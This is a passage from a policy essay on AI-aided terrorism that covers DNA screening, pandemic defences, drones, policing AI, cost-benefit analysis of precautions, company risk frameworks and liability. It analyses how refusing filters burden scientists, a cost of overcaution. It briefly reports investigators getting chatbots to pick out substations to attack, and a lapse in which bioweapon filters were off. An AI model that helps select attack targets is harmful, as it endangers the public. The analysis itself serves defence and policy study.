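Suppliers pay for most of the screening and can pass the cost on to customers, which puts companies that screen at a disadvantage against those that don't. This is one reason major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening rules beyond federally funded buyers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want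 to sell to American laboratories.

### Catching an outbreak early and slowing it down

An attacker who gets past these checks still has to cause an outbreak, and a prepared society can make that outbreak smaller. If each infected person infects three others, finding the disease two rounds of infection earlier means finding it when there are a ninth as many new cases.

**Detection.** Doctors can report unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can look for a pathogen's genetic material in sewage. Many governments expanded sewage testing during the Covid pandemic. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to be paralysed, so the health service offered young children in the city another vaccine dose. A new pathogen is harder to find, because routine tests look for specific known pathogens. Scientists can instead sequence all the genetic material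 in a sample, but that costs more and produces far more data to interpret.

Governments pay for most of these defences, and interest tends to fade between pandemics. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat.

**Masks and indoor air.** An N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of test particles in a laboratory, whatever virus they might carry. It protects less in ordinary life because people wear masks loosely or take them off. Hospitals and governments stockpile masks, but they have to replace old ones and get the masks to people quickly. Filters and ventilation work without people having to remember to use them. American engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it does little until a law requires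 it or a building's owner adopts it. The owner usually pays, while much of the benefit goes to visitors and the people they would have infected.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that cleaner air, cheap virus detectors and masks bring to an end within two months. His story is a goal rather than evidence, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. Suppose cleaner air cuts transmission by 40 percent, and masks and staying at home halve what is left. Each infected person then infects only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 times as many people as before. Starting from ten cases, and ignoring immunity, the outbreak develops like this:

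| People each case infects without defences | With defences | New cases in the tenth round, without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 590,000 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 98 million | 577 |

The same measures end the milder outbreak but only slow the other one. Slowing it still gives scientists time to make a vaccine.

**Vaccines.** The first widely used Covid vaccines reached the public less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. In a 2023 essay, Buterin hopes to cut that time to a month. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's potential to expand such solutions deserves at least as much attention as its dangers. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine, but people still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. Companies have little reason to prepare vaccines for diseases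 that may never appear, so governments and charities have to pay in advance. That money isn't secure. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can adapt fastest.

In the invented country used earlier, AI doubled expected deaths from biological attacks from 10 to 20 a year. Defences that halved the deaths per attack would cancel the increase. They would also save lives in natural pandemics, so a government could justify them even if it thought a biological attack very unlikely.

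*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), presents such preparation as a form of deterrence too. Someone who expects an attack to do little damage has less reason to attempt it. Preparation could therefore reduce the number of attempts as well as the harm they do, though this assumes that attackers know about the defences and judge them correctly.

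### Bombs, crowds, power grids and drones

**Explosive ingredients.** A chatbot can explain how to make a bomb but can't supply the chemicals. Since 2021, EU rules have banned shops from selling the general public certain chemicals above set strengths, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Shops and legitimate customers bear much of the cost. The United States required high-risk chemical sites to protect their stocks from theft and other dangers until Congress let the programme expire in July 2023.

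It is hard to tell how many bombings such rules prevent, because nobody can count the bombs that people failed to build. Someone who can't get the ingredients may use a gun or a vehicle instead. The rules still save lives if that attack kills fewer people than the bomb would have, but sometimes it kills as many or more.

**Public places.** Barriers can keep vehicles away from crowds, and trained staff can get people out faster. A British law of 2025 requires most venues that expect 200 or more people to plan for an attack, and sets stricter duties for those that expect 800 or more. The government allowed at least two years before the law takes effect, so it wasn't yet in force in 2026. Venues will pay most of the cost. Protecting one place may partly shift the danger to another, because an attacker can go to the next street.

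**Power grids.** GAO's investigators got chatbots to pick out specific substations to attack. Utilities can put walls and cameras around these sites, and US rules already require owners to protect the most critical ones. They can also keep spare transformers and build alternative routes for electricity, so that losing one site doesn't black out a city. This spare capacity also helps after a storm or a cyberattack, while walls help mainly against intruders. Customers usually pay for these measures through their electricity bills.

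**Drones.** Defenders find drones with radar, cameras, radio receivers or microphones, then jam them, catch them in nets or shoot them down. The CSIS brief says the war in Ukraine has sped up the use of AI to recognise drones by their sound and intercept them cheaply. A defender who fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of money or missiles first.

Ukraine has shown that these methods can work in a war, but a city has to use them without jamming other people's signals or dropping wreckage on a crowd. Governments therefore restrict who may use them. US law largely reserved the power to stop drones for federal agencies until Congress extended it to trained state and local police in December 2025. Governments pay for most of this equipment, and protecting every public event would be far too expensive.

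**Crude attacks.** These measures do little to stop a man with a knife. Most attackers use simple weapons, so this is a serious objection to presenting resilience as an answer to terrorism in general. But AI adds least to the simplest attacks, so the gap matters less for judging defences against AI than for judging counterterrorism as a whole. Some of the best protection against crude attacks comes afterwards, from bystanders who know how to stop bleeding and ambulances that arrive quickly, which reduce deaths whatever the weapon.

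The places where terrorists kill the most people often have the weakest defences. The Nigerian army's trenches kept out Boko Haram's motorcycles until fighters learned to jump the trenches. A government fighting an insurgency may have little money for anything more elaborate, so richer countries would have to help pay.

### AI for police and intelligence services

Some defensive AI software learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything unusual. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) compares this approach to an immune system. The comparison works better for computer networks than for people, because most unusual human behaviour is harmless.

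**Sorting tips.** In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI about a young man in Florida who might attack a school. Staff didn't pass the warning to the local office, and about six weeks later he killed 17 people in Parkland. The US Justice Department has since listed an FBI system that uses AI to help identify the most urgent tips.

Suppose an agency gets 1,000 tips a day, one of them about a real plot, and its staff can examine only 100. If they choose at random, they have a 10 percent chance of reaching the real one that day. If software ranks it in the top 100 four times out of five, their chance rises to 80 percent. But one time in five, it will be among the tips that staff now consider unimportant, so somebody should keep checking samples of those. Even a perfect ranking would not have prevented the Parkland shooting unless someone had then called the local office.

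**Finding propaganda.** Online platforms use AI to find terrorist posts, including new ones that match no known file. The CSIS brief reports Meta's claim to have invested billions of dollars and to have almost 40,000 people working on safety and security. EU law requires platforms to take down terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Fast removal means fewer people see a post on that platform. It is much less clear how many attacks this prevents, since supporters can move elsewhere and few viewers would have become violent anyway.

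**Supporting investigations.** AI can transcribe and translate phone calls, follow vehicles in drone or satellite images, and connect records held by different agencies. This probably saves investigators a lot of time, and they can check a translation against the recording. Predictions are harder to check. The CSIS brief describes systems that turn a person's calls into a "threat score" and others that try to predict when and where a group will attack.

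Governments pay for these systems, but the public seldom learns how well they work. Agencies have good reasons to hide some details from terrorists, but secrecy also lets them keep using software that doesn't work. They could publish how many people a system flagged, and how many of those cases led investigators to a plot, without revealing how it chose them.

The false alarms that limit company monitoring are a greater threat to liberty when the state does the flagging, because the state can search homes, stop people from travelling and lock them up. Scanning everybody's messages for signs of extremism would be far more intrusive than ranking tips that people have already sent in. The CSIS brief adds that governments may accept weaker evidence against foreigners entering a country than against citizens in a criminal case, so foreigners would bear more of the mistakes.

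Buterin fears a government that lets a protest go ahead, then quietly uses surveillance to find the participants. With AI to interpret the data, a small elite could watch a whole country without thousands of willing officials. This could become a danger even if the government that buys the system isn't a dictatorship, because a later government will inherit it.

The CSIS brief recommends independent audits, transparent oversight and review by judges. These would help most if the auditors could stop a system that failed, and they depend on the government obeying the courts. Buterin's answer is to favour defences that work without identifying anyone. Air filters, vehicle barriers, vaccines and spare transformers all meet this test. DNA screening requires identity checks, but only for people buying something unusual.

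### When does the same AI help defenders more?

Kapoor and Narayanan take their most encouraging example from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download tools that find software flaws much faster than a person can. Both attackers and the companies that wrote the software could use these tools, but the companies had better access to their own systems, and one repair could protect every customer. Defenders gained more in the end, though earlier on teenagers could bring down major websites.

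Physical defence lacks most of these advantages. A city can't copy a barrier the way a company copies a software update, and an attacker can pick the one station without a barrier. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps biological attackers faster than defenders, because its advice may improve rapidly while the factories and buildings that defenders need do not.

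That argument is right about the speed of defence, but it leaves out the attacker's physical problems. He also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and must keep all of it secret. Each step gives somebody a chance to notice him. If a plot has five steps and each carries a 10 percent chance of discovery, he has a 59 percent chance of staying hidden (0.9⁵).

Now suppose both sides get better AI. Investigators double the chance of discovery at each step to 20 percent, and the attacker's AI lets him skip one step, such as asking an expert for help. His chance of staying hidden falls to 41 percent (0.8⁴), so defence has gained more. If AI lets him skip three steps, his chance is 64 percent (0.8²), which is higher than before either side got better AI.

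AI should therefore help defenders more than attackers when an attack still needs many steps that others can see, or when one repair protects everybody, but less when it replaces the people and purchases that used to give attackers away. For example, if AI lets an attacker work without an accomplice, better DNA screening can't restore the chance that the accomplice would have exposed him, but it might still stop him when he tries to buy the DNA.

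### How much do extra layers add?

Every defence fails sometimes, so most advocates want several. If three defences each stop half of the attempts that reach them, and each works independently of the others, one attempt in eight gets through (½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛).

Layers often fail together, though. Suppose half of the attackers are careless, and each layer stops 90 percent of them. The other half are skilled, and each layer stops only 10 percent of them. Each layer still stops half of all attempts on average. But the share that gets past all three is now

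0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ ≈ 36.5 percent,

or about 29 attempts out of 80. Nearly all the successful attackers are skilled. In the worst case, whatever beats one layer beats all of them, and 40 attempts succeed.

Three checks that rely on the same list of dangerous sequences therefore add much less protection than they seem to, because a sequence missing from the list passes all three. Similarly, an insider at a respected laboratory could pass every check that depends on a customer's reputation. Scharfman and Strahle divide biological defence into delaying, detecting, withstanding and combating a threat, which is a better way to choose layers because an order that gets past screening software doesn't help a virus get through an air filter.

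### Will the defences be ready in time?

The slow pace of the American DNA policy is a bad sign, because open models catch up with hosted ones in months. President Trump ordered a revised system in May 2025. The White House published it 15 months after the deadline, and it takes full effect in October 2027, almost two and a half years after the order.

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, open models match it six months later, and the defence takes 30 months to build. Attackers can then use the ability freely for 24 months before the defence is ready. Doubling the open models' lag to a year would cut that to 18 months. Building the defence twice as fast would cut it to nine, and forecasting the ability a year ahead and starting work then would cut it to 12. Delaying open release helps, but in this example governments would gain more by starting the defence earlier or building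 it faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments don't build resilience because it needs laws, money and cooperation from many agencies, any of which can hold it up. They admit that the US government isn't known for doing this well. A president can much more easily put pressure on a few AI companies. This makes restrictions tempting, but it also weakens their case for relying on resilience, because leaving AI unrestricted won't make a country safer if its government can't organise the defences.

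Some defences don't have to wait for a national plan. A hospital can stock masks, a city can test its sewage, and a DNA supplier can screen every customer before a law requires it. Even a defence that arrives too late for this year's AI models could still protect people from attacks aided by later ones.

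## When is it reasonable to accept the risk that remains?

A country that finished all these defences would still suffer some attacks. Giving up AI would remove AI's share of the danger, but hardly anyone proposes it, and terrorists would still have guns, knives and explosives. Every other policy leaves some of AI's risk in place, so the disagreement between supporters of strict and loose rules is about how much risk to accept and what to give up to reduce it.

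People who deny that AI has changed the threat think there is little risk to reduce. Accepting the remaining risk is a different position, because it is compatible with thinking that AI makes attacks a good deal more dangerous. People who hold it believe that the burdens of further precautions would outweigh the benefits. They should estimate the risk, keep measuring it and prepare for attacks that succeed. They should also change their minds if AI becomes more dangerous or a precaution becomes less burdensome.

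A company can't accept a risk it hasn't noticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's protections that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and that the company disclosed in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Even if all the contractors were harmless, Anthropic ran a risk for eleven months that it had never decided to take.

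### When does a precaution pay for itself?

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the libertarian Cato Institute, has worked for years with Mark Stewart, an Australian expert on infrastructure risk, on whether counterterrorism is worth its cost. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use only four numbers: the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, how far a measure reduces the risk, and what the measure costs. A measure pays if

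**fall in the yearly probability of an attack × loss from the attack > yearly cost of the measure.**

For attacks that happen more than once a year, the first term is the number of attacks averted.

Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Mueller and Stewart work backwards. They calculate how many attacks a measure would have to avert to break even, then ask whether that number is believable. For a measure that costs $1 billion a year, the answers vary enormously:

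| Attack | Loss | What the measure must avert to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 10 a year |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 2 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 1 every 5 years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 1 every 200 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 5,000 years |
| Severe pandemic | $10 trillion | 1 every 10,000 years |

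The pandemic figure is an assumption, and the other losses are estimates that Mueller and Stewart use. These estimates include indirect losses, which is why the Boston bombing, which killed three people, cost more than the Fort Hood shooting, which killed 13. The search for the bombers closed businesses and kept visitors away for days.

It would be hard for one measure to stop two Boston-sized attacks a year. In the twelve years after September 2001, Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or carrying out violence in the United States. The attacks killed 19 Americans in total, and few of the plots seemed capable of causing $500 million in damage. The count left out other kinds of terrorists and ended before 2016, when a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. Even so, a country would have to face far more large plots than this for the measure to break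 even.

Mueller and Stewart used this method to argue that the United States had probably overspent after 2001. Its annual domestic counterterrorism budget had grown by about $75 billion, and to be justified, that increase would have to avert 150 Boston-sized attacks a year. But they think some precautions, such as strengthened cockpit doors, were worth the money. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would break even if it cut the risk by 90 percent and the country would otherwise suffer an attack like the one in September 2001 once every 60 years.

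The $1 billion measure would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of the pandemic by only 1 in 10,000. The forecasters who followed the Active Site trial put the chance of a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2 percent, or 20 in 10,000. If such an outbreak cost $10 trillion, the measure would have to remove a twentieth of that risk to pay for itself. If it cost $1 trillion, the smallest cost that counted in the forecasters' question, the measure would have to remove half.

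It is therefore consistent to tolerate a chatbot's occasional help with ordinary attacks and still demand strict precautions against pandemics, because the same rule leads to different precautions when the losses are so different.

The rule doesn't justify ignoring conventional attacks, though, because some precautions are cheap. In the earlier example of a company with 1.2 billion users, staff needed about 20,000 hours to review the accounts its detector flagged. At $100 an hour, the review costs $2 million and would pay for itself if it prevented one Boston-sized attack every 250 years.

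It also doesn't justify unlimited spending to prevent biological attacks. In the invented country used throughout, AI raised expected deaths from such attacks to 20 a year. Mueller and Stewart value a life at $6 million to $7 million, so those deaths represent a loss of at most $140 million a year. A $1 billion measure would cost more than it saved even if it prevented all of them. If total losses were ten times the value of the lives lost, as estimated for the September 2001 attacks, the measure would still have to prevent more than 70 percent of the losses to justify its cost. The case for very expensive precautions depends on diseases that could spread widely enough to cost trillions.

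### What if nobody knows the odds?

Working backwards avoids the need to know probabilities only when people can judge whether the answer is plausible. They can compare a figure of two large bombings a year with the historical record. But nobody can observe whether a precaution has removed one chance in 10,000 of a pandemic, so two experts could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred and never learn who was right.

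The largest imaginable loss can also dominate the calculation. If the pandemic cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the measure would need to cut its probability by only 1 in 100,000. People can justify almost any precaution this way by imagining a bad enough outcome.

Mueller and Stewart similarly criticise American officials for concentrating on worst cases and for "adding, rather than multiplying, the probabilities" (abstract quoted in Schneier, 2011, *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis*). If an attacker needs five independent steps to go right, each with a 20 percent chance, he succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵). People easily forget how unlikely that is when they picture the attack.

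The same multiplication can make AI more worrying, because small improvements at each step can combine into a large one. If AI raised each of the five chances from 20 to 30 percent, his overall chance would grow almost eightfold. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since somebody who manages one hard task is more likely to manage the next. Multiplying the chances is still better than assuming the worst.

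A reasonable compromise is to count an extreme loss only if someone can describe how it would happen and what evidence would make it more or less likely. Vague fears would then not justify precautions, but a pandemic started by a trained biologist using a capable model would still count, because researchers can describe the steps and test some of them.

Mueller and Stewart also argue that officials should be roughly risk neutral, which means treating a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. The US budget office has recommended this approach for public spending. It makes sense for losses a country can absorb, since good and bad luck even out over many decisions. It makes less sense for a loss of $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. People pay more for home insurance than they lose on average because a fire could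 ruin them, and a society can sensibly pay extra to avoid ruin for the same reason.

### Who agreed to take the risk?

Adding up the benefits and harms doesn't show who gains and who loses. An AI company earns revenue and its customers get help, but a pandemic would also kill people who have never used a chatbot, in countries whose governments had no say in whether the AI was released. These people did not choose the risk, and nobody has offered to compensate them for it.

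This is a strong objection to letting companies decide alone. But it doesn't justify forbidding all risk, because precautions also affect people who never agreed to them. If a filter slows the development of a drug, some patients will die waiting for it. A government can't get everyone's consent to its rules on roads, power stations or medicines, but it can give the public a say through elections and compensate people who are harmed.

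The public also judges terrorism differently from accidents. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual amount. For the Fort Hood shooting, where almost all the damage was death and injury, this would nearly double the loss. The change matters much less when an attack disrupts a whole city. Doubling the value of the three lives lost in the Boston Marathon bombing adds only about $20 million to a loss of $500 million, because most of it came from injuries, disruption and the response to the attack.

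Some of that response is a choice, such as the wars that followed September 2001, which cost far more than the attack. Mueller and Stewart leave those wars out of their main estimate. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they call avoiding overreaction by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. A government might therefore reduce the damage at almost no cost by preparing the public for the possibility of an AI-aided attack.

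People can have good reasons to fear a bomb more than a car crash. A successful attacker may try again, and others may copy him, while one crash doesn't make the next more likely. Many people also think the state has a special duty to prevent murder. Cost-benefit analysis can include the risk of further attacks, but it has no obvious way to weigh that duty.

### What strict precautions cost

The sceptics' point that counterterrorism has limited money and attention applies here, but filters also burden users. When a filter refuses a harmless question about viruses, a scientist loses time and may abandon a useful line of work. Suppose a filter takes an hour a month from each of 100,000 researchers. At $80 an hour, the lost time is worth $96 million a year, so the filter would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by about 1 in 100,000.

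Lost time may be the smaller part of a restriction's cost. The biology that helps an attacker also helps people who make vaccines, so a restriction can increase extreme losses as well as prevent them. Suppose a restriction reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate pandemic by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $1 billion a year. But it also slows vaccine research, so that a natural pandemic, expected once in fifty years, costs 1 percent more. That adds 0.02 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $2 billion a year to expected losses, so the restriction does more harm than good.

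These numbers are invented, and a filter that blocked only a few kinds of question would probably slow vaccine research much less. Still, a company that counts only the attacks it might prevent will restrict too much. It can reduce the problem by exempting trusted users from some filters, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for. This helps scientists at well-known institutions more than it helps a student or a researcher at a small laboratory in a poorer country.

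### What companies and lawmakers accept

Companies rarely publish a break-even calculation. Instead they name dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards once a model has them.

Anthropic's policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has two weapons thresholds, both limited to chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that might do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of Covid-19. Anthropic's separate compliance framework covers a wider range of dangers, including cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons.

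OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it could help a novice make a known threat. The danger OpenAI names is that terrorists would attack with such weapons more often. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying the thresholds in September.

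OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets new laws. The framework starts from a much lower level of harm, and its figures resemble those in California's SB 53, which applies to the largest developers.

| Rule | Size of harm | Weapons it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | "Catastrophic", with no number of deaths | Chemical and biological |
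| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Chemical and biological, with nuclear and radiological still under study |
| OpenAI's governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | All CBRN weapons |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | All CBRN weapons |

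The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four main dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies are also expected to look for others and to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern as California's law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. The agreement between these laws is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because lawmakers partly adopted the companies' own list of dangers.

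None of these thresholds includes a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose residual risk is above an acceptable level, and to record why it accepted the risk. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, as Anthropic did in May 2025. But two companies could publish the same threshold even if one tolerated a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster and the other only 1 in a million. Without a stated maximum, outsiders can't check whether a company's precautions are justified or sufficient.

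### Does anyone set a limit for conventional attacks?

In *Closing the Gap* (2026), Nathan Heath, who runs an AI safety start-up, compares how companies and governments treat terrorism. Heath finds that none of the main frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treats terrorism as a distinct risk, and neither does the EU code. OpenAI mentions terrorists, but only as people who might use CBRN weapons.

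This is almost inevitable given how OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. Its preparedness framework tracks a danger only if it could cause severe harm and is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. Terrorists could already bomb a train in 2021. Even if AI helped someone who could not have done so before, the bombing would probably kill too few people to count as severe harm.

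OpenAI's lower threshold makes the gap clearer. The London bombings killed 52 people and the Madrid train bombings of 2004 killed 191, so both exceeded 50 deaths. But the framework has no category for a person who uses AI to plan a bombing. Under California's law, a model's help with an ordinary bomb doesn't count as a catastrophic risk however many people die, unless the AI acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control.

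These rules also apply to one incident at a time. Twenty attacks that each kill five people cause 100 deaths, yet none comes near the threshold. In the invented country, AI added about nine expected deaths a year through conventional attacks and ten through biological ones. A framework limited to large single incidents would leave out nearly half of the increase.

Companies do act against conventional terrorism in other ways, such as banning it in their usage policies. Anthropic (2026) lists conventional weapons development among the seven kinds of misuse in its September report. Anthropic also tests its models on simulated intelligence and weapons tasks, and has found them improving consistently.

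OpenAI went further in October by tightening limits on what ChatGPT tells users about weapons and past mass attacks (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no baseline for the more than 200 law enforcement referrals it made in the third quarter of 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether the number is high or low. It plans to start publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

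So the companies do consider conventional attacks, but they have not set a public limit on the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have said what protections they would need before releasing a new model if tests showed it could help a novice make a biological weapon. They have made no comparable promise about a model that is unusually good at planning bombings. By releasing such models, they accept some risk of conventional attacks without stating how much.

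There are reasonable arguments for this gap, but they are arguments for choosing modest, cheap precautions, and a company could explain that choice in a page or two. OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and the break-even calculation supports giving pandemics priority. A threshold for conventional attacks would also be hard to write, because nobody has run the trials that would show how much AI helps.

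Heath wants regular tests by people posing as terrorists, a shared system for reporting how terrorists misuse models, and permanent staff working on the subject at government AI institutes. He works as a tester for OpenAI and Anthropic and his start-up sells related expertise, so he could benefit from the first proposal. It is still sensible, because such tests would cost little compared with the $1 billion measure above and could provide the evidence needed for a threshold.

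### Who should decide?

The people who would gain most from releasing a model usually decide whether it is safe enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer approve the company's risk reports. At OpenAI, senior leaders can accept or reject the advice of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees them.

Outside reviewers can catch weak reasoning in a company's risk assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic report about AI automating research and judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. That subject has little to do with terrorism, but reviewers could find the same problem in claims about weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release. The policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances, such as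 when the company withholds important information about a highly capable model. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can also request one but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Competition makes it harder for a company to keep to its own limit. Anthropic once promised to keep the risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a similar clause at OpenAI, which covers rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. Each company's reasoning is understandable, but together the two policies could let the accepted risk rise without anyone choosing the new level. As a useful but internal check, Anthropic requires its board and the trust to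 approve a release that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

Legislatures are better placed to set the level of acceptable risk, because they can bind every company in their country and voters can remove their members. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. However, governments tend to be too cautious, because voters blame politicians much more for an attack than for a medicine that arrived late. This can lead to the kind of spending that Mueller and Stewart criticise. A law that required regulators to publish the expected benefits and drawbacks of each restriction, including the harm to research, would make overreaction easier to see.

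### Who should pay after an attack?

If a company had to pay for the harm its model caused, it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. But it would be hard to show that the model caused anything. In the invented country, AI raised a conventional plot's chance of success from 25 to 30 percent. One in six successful attacks would therefore have failed without AI, but nobody can tell which ones. American civil courts generally ask whether a defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A one-in-six chance falls well short of that, so the victims would get nothing from the company. A law could instead make the company pay a sixth of the loss after each successful attack.

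Courts have also been reluctant to blame technology companies for what terrorists do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul by letting the group use their services. A court might decide differently about a chatbot that writes an attack plan, because it does much more than carry somebody else's message. Cases such as British Columbia's suit against OpenAI could help settle what a company must do when it sees a warning. The question is harder for developers of open-weight models, because they can't see the warning.

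Liability works badly for the largest losses. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $10 trillion pandemic, so the most its owners can lose is $1 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion would be worth the money to them only if it cut the probability of such a pandemic by at least 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the reduction society should require. Liability is therefore best suited to the conventional attacks that the frameworks leave out, while pandemics need rules that apply before a model is released.

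Insurance could help by making companies pay every year for a remote risk, and insurers could charge less to those with good monitoring. But insurers need data on past losses to set a price, and they withdraw when they can't estimate a risk. After the September 11 attacks, many stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed that the government would share the largest losses.

A similar promise to AI companies would protect victims, but it would also leave taxpayers with the worst risks while the companies kept the profits. To deal with this problem in nuclear power, the United States requires operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, in return for a cap on what they owe. AI developers could pay into such a fund in advance, with lower rates for those with better safeguards. Victims could then claim compensation without proving what a chatbot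 had contributed. After the September 2001 attacks, a government fund paid about $7 billion to the injured and to the families of the dead, most of whom gave up their right to sue the airlines.

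## Which of these positions can be held together?

A country could set up a compensation fund like this and still monitor chatbots, guard model weights and stockpile masks. Most of the five positions are compatible as policies. Conflicts usually arise between people's reasons for them, because a fact that justifies one position can undermine another.

### What each position takes for granted

Each position depends on at least one factual claim:

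- People who want to secure the weights because of terrorism assume that AI gives attackers real uplift, and that attackers can't already get nearly as much from models anyone can download.
- People who want release with monitoring assume that companies can catch or put off most dangerous users.
- People who want to build defences assume that defences can keep pace with attackers.
- People who deny that the threat has changed assume that the uplift has been small so far.
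- People who accept the residual risk assume that the remaining harm is tolerable, given what it would take to reduce it.

The claim that downloadable models are nearly as helpful as hosted ones can be used to argue for or against publishing model weights. If it is already true of public models, withholding the weights of one more model achieves little. If it would become true only when a company published its best model, it is the main reason not to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open models at "only several months". Both conditions can therefore hold at once, since open models may match hosted models from several months ago and still fall short of the newest ones.

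Four of the five positions are policies, and anyone could adopt all four. Factual claims contradict each other if they can't both be true, but policies conflict outright only if nobody can carry out both, as with publishing a model's weights and keeping them secret. Much more often, one policy makes another less useful without making it pointless. Sometimes two policies are compatible, but a person's reason for one contradicts something else they believe.

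| Pair | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the weights + release with monitoring | Strengthen each other | Blocking a user achieves more if he has no equally good model to turn to. |
| Secure the weights + build defences | Compatible, with some tension | Secrecy gives defenders time, but it also denies them models they could adapt and run themselves. |
| Secure the weights + deny that the threat has changed | Contradictory if the reason is terrorism today | Secrecy can't prevent harm that AI doesn't add. Spying, crime or future models could still justify it. |
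| Secure the weights + accept the residual risk | Compatible | Someone can guard the most dangerous models and accept what is left. |
| Release with monitoring + build defences | Compatible, though each reduces the other's value | An attack that a defence would have stopped anyway is not one that monitoring needs to prevent. |
| Release with monitoring + deny that the threat has changed | Compatible, but the case for monitoring is weaker | A chat log can lead police to a plotter even if the chatbot taught him nothing. |
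| Release with monitoring + accept the residual risk | Compatible | Monitoring also helps to show whether the accepted risk is growing. |
| Build defences + deny that the threat has changed | Compatible | Air filters and vehicle barriers work against attackers who never use AI. |
| Build defences + accept the residual risk | Compatible | Better defences leave less to accept, though people who feel comfortable with a risk may not pay for them. |
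| Deny that the threat has changed + accept the residual risk | Compatible | If AI adds little, there is little of AI's risk to accept. |

### Denying the threat while guarding the weights

Suppose an official says that AI has made no difference to terrorism and also that companies must keep their model weights secret to stop terrorists. If AI has made no difference because it can't help terrorists, secrecy protects nobody from them. In that case, the official has to give up one of the claims or offer a different reason for secrecy.

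The official can honestly hold these positions together in several ways. The official could be talking about terrorism up to now and expect later models to help attackers more. That is consistent, but the forecast needs its own evidence. Secrecy could also be a precaution against spies or criminal hackers, in which case terrorism should not be part of the argument.

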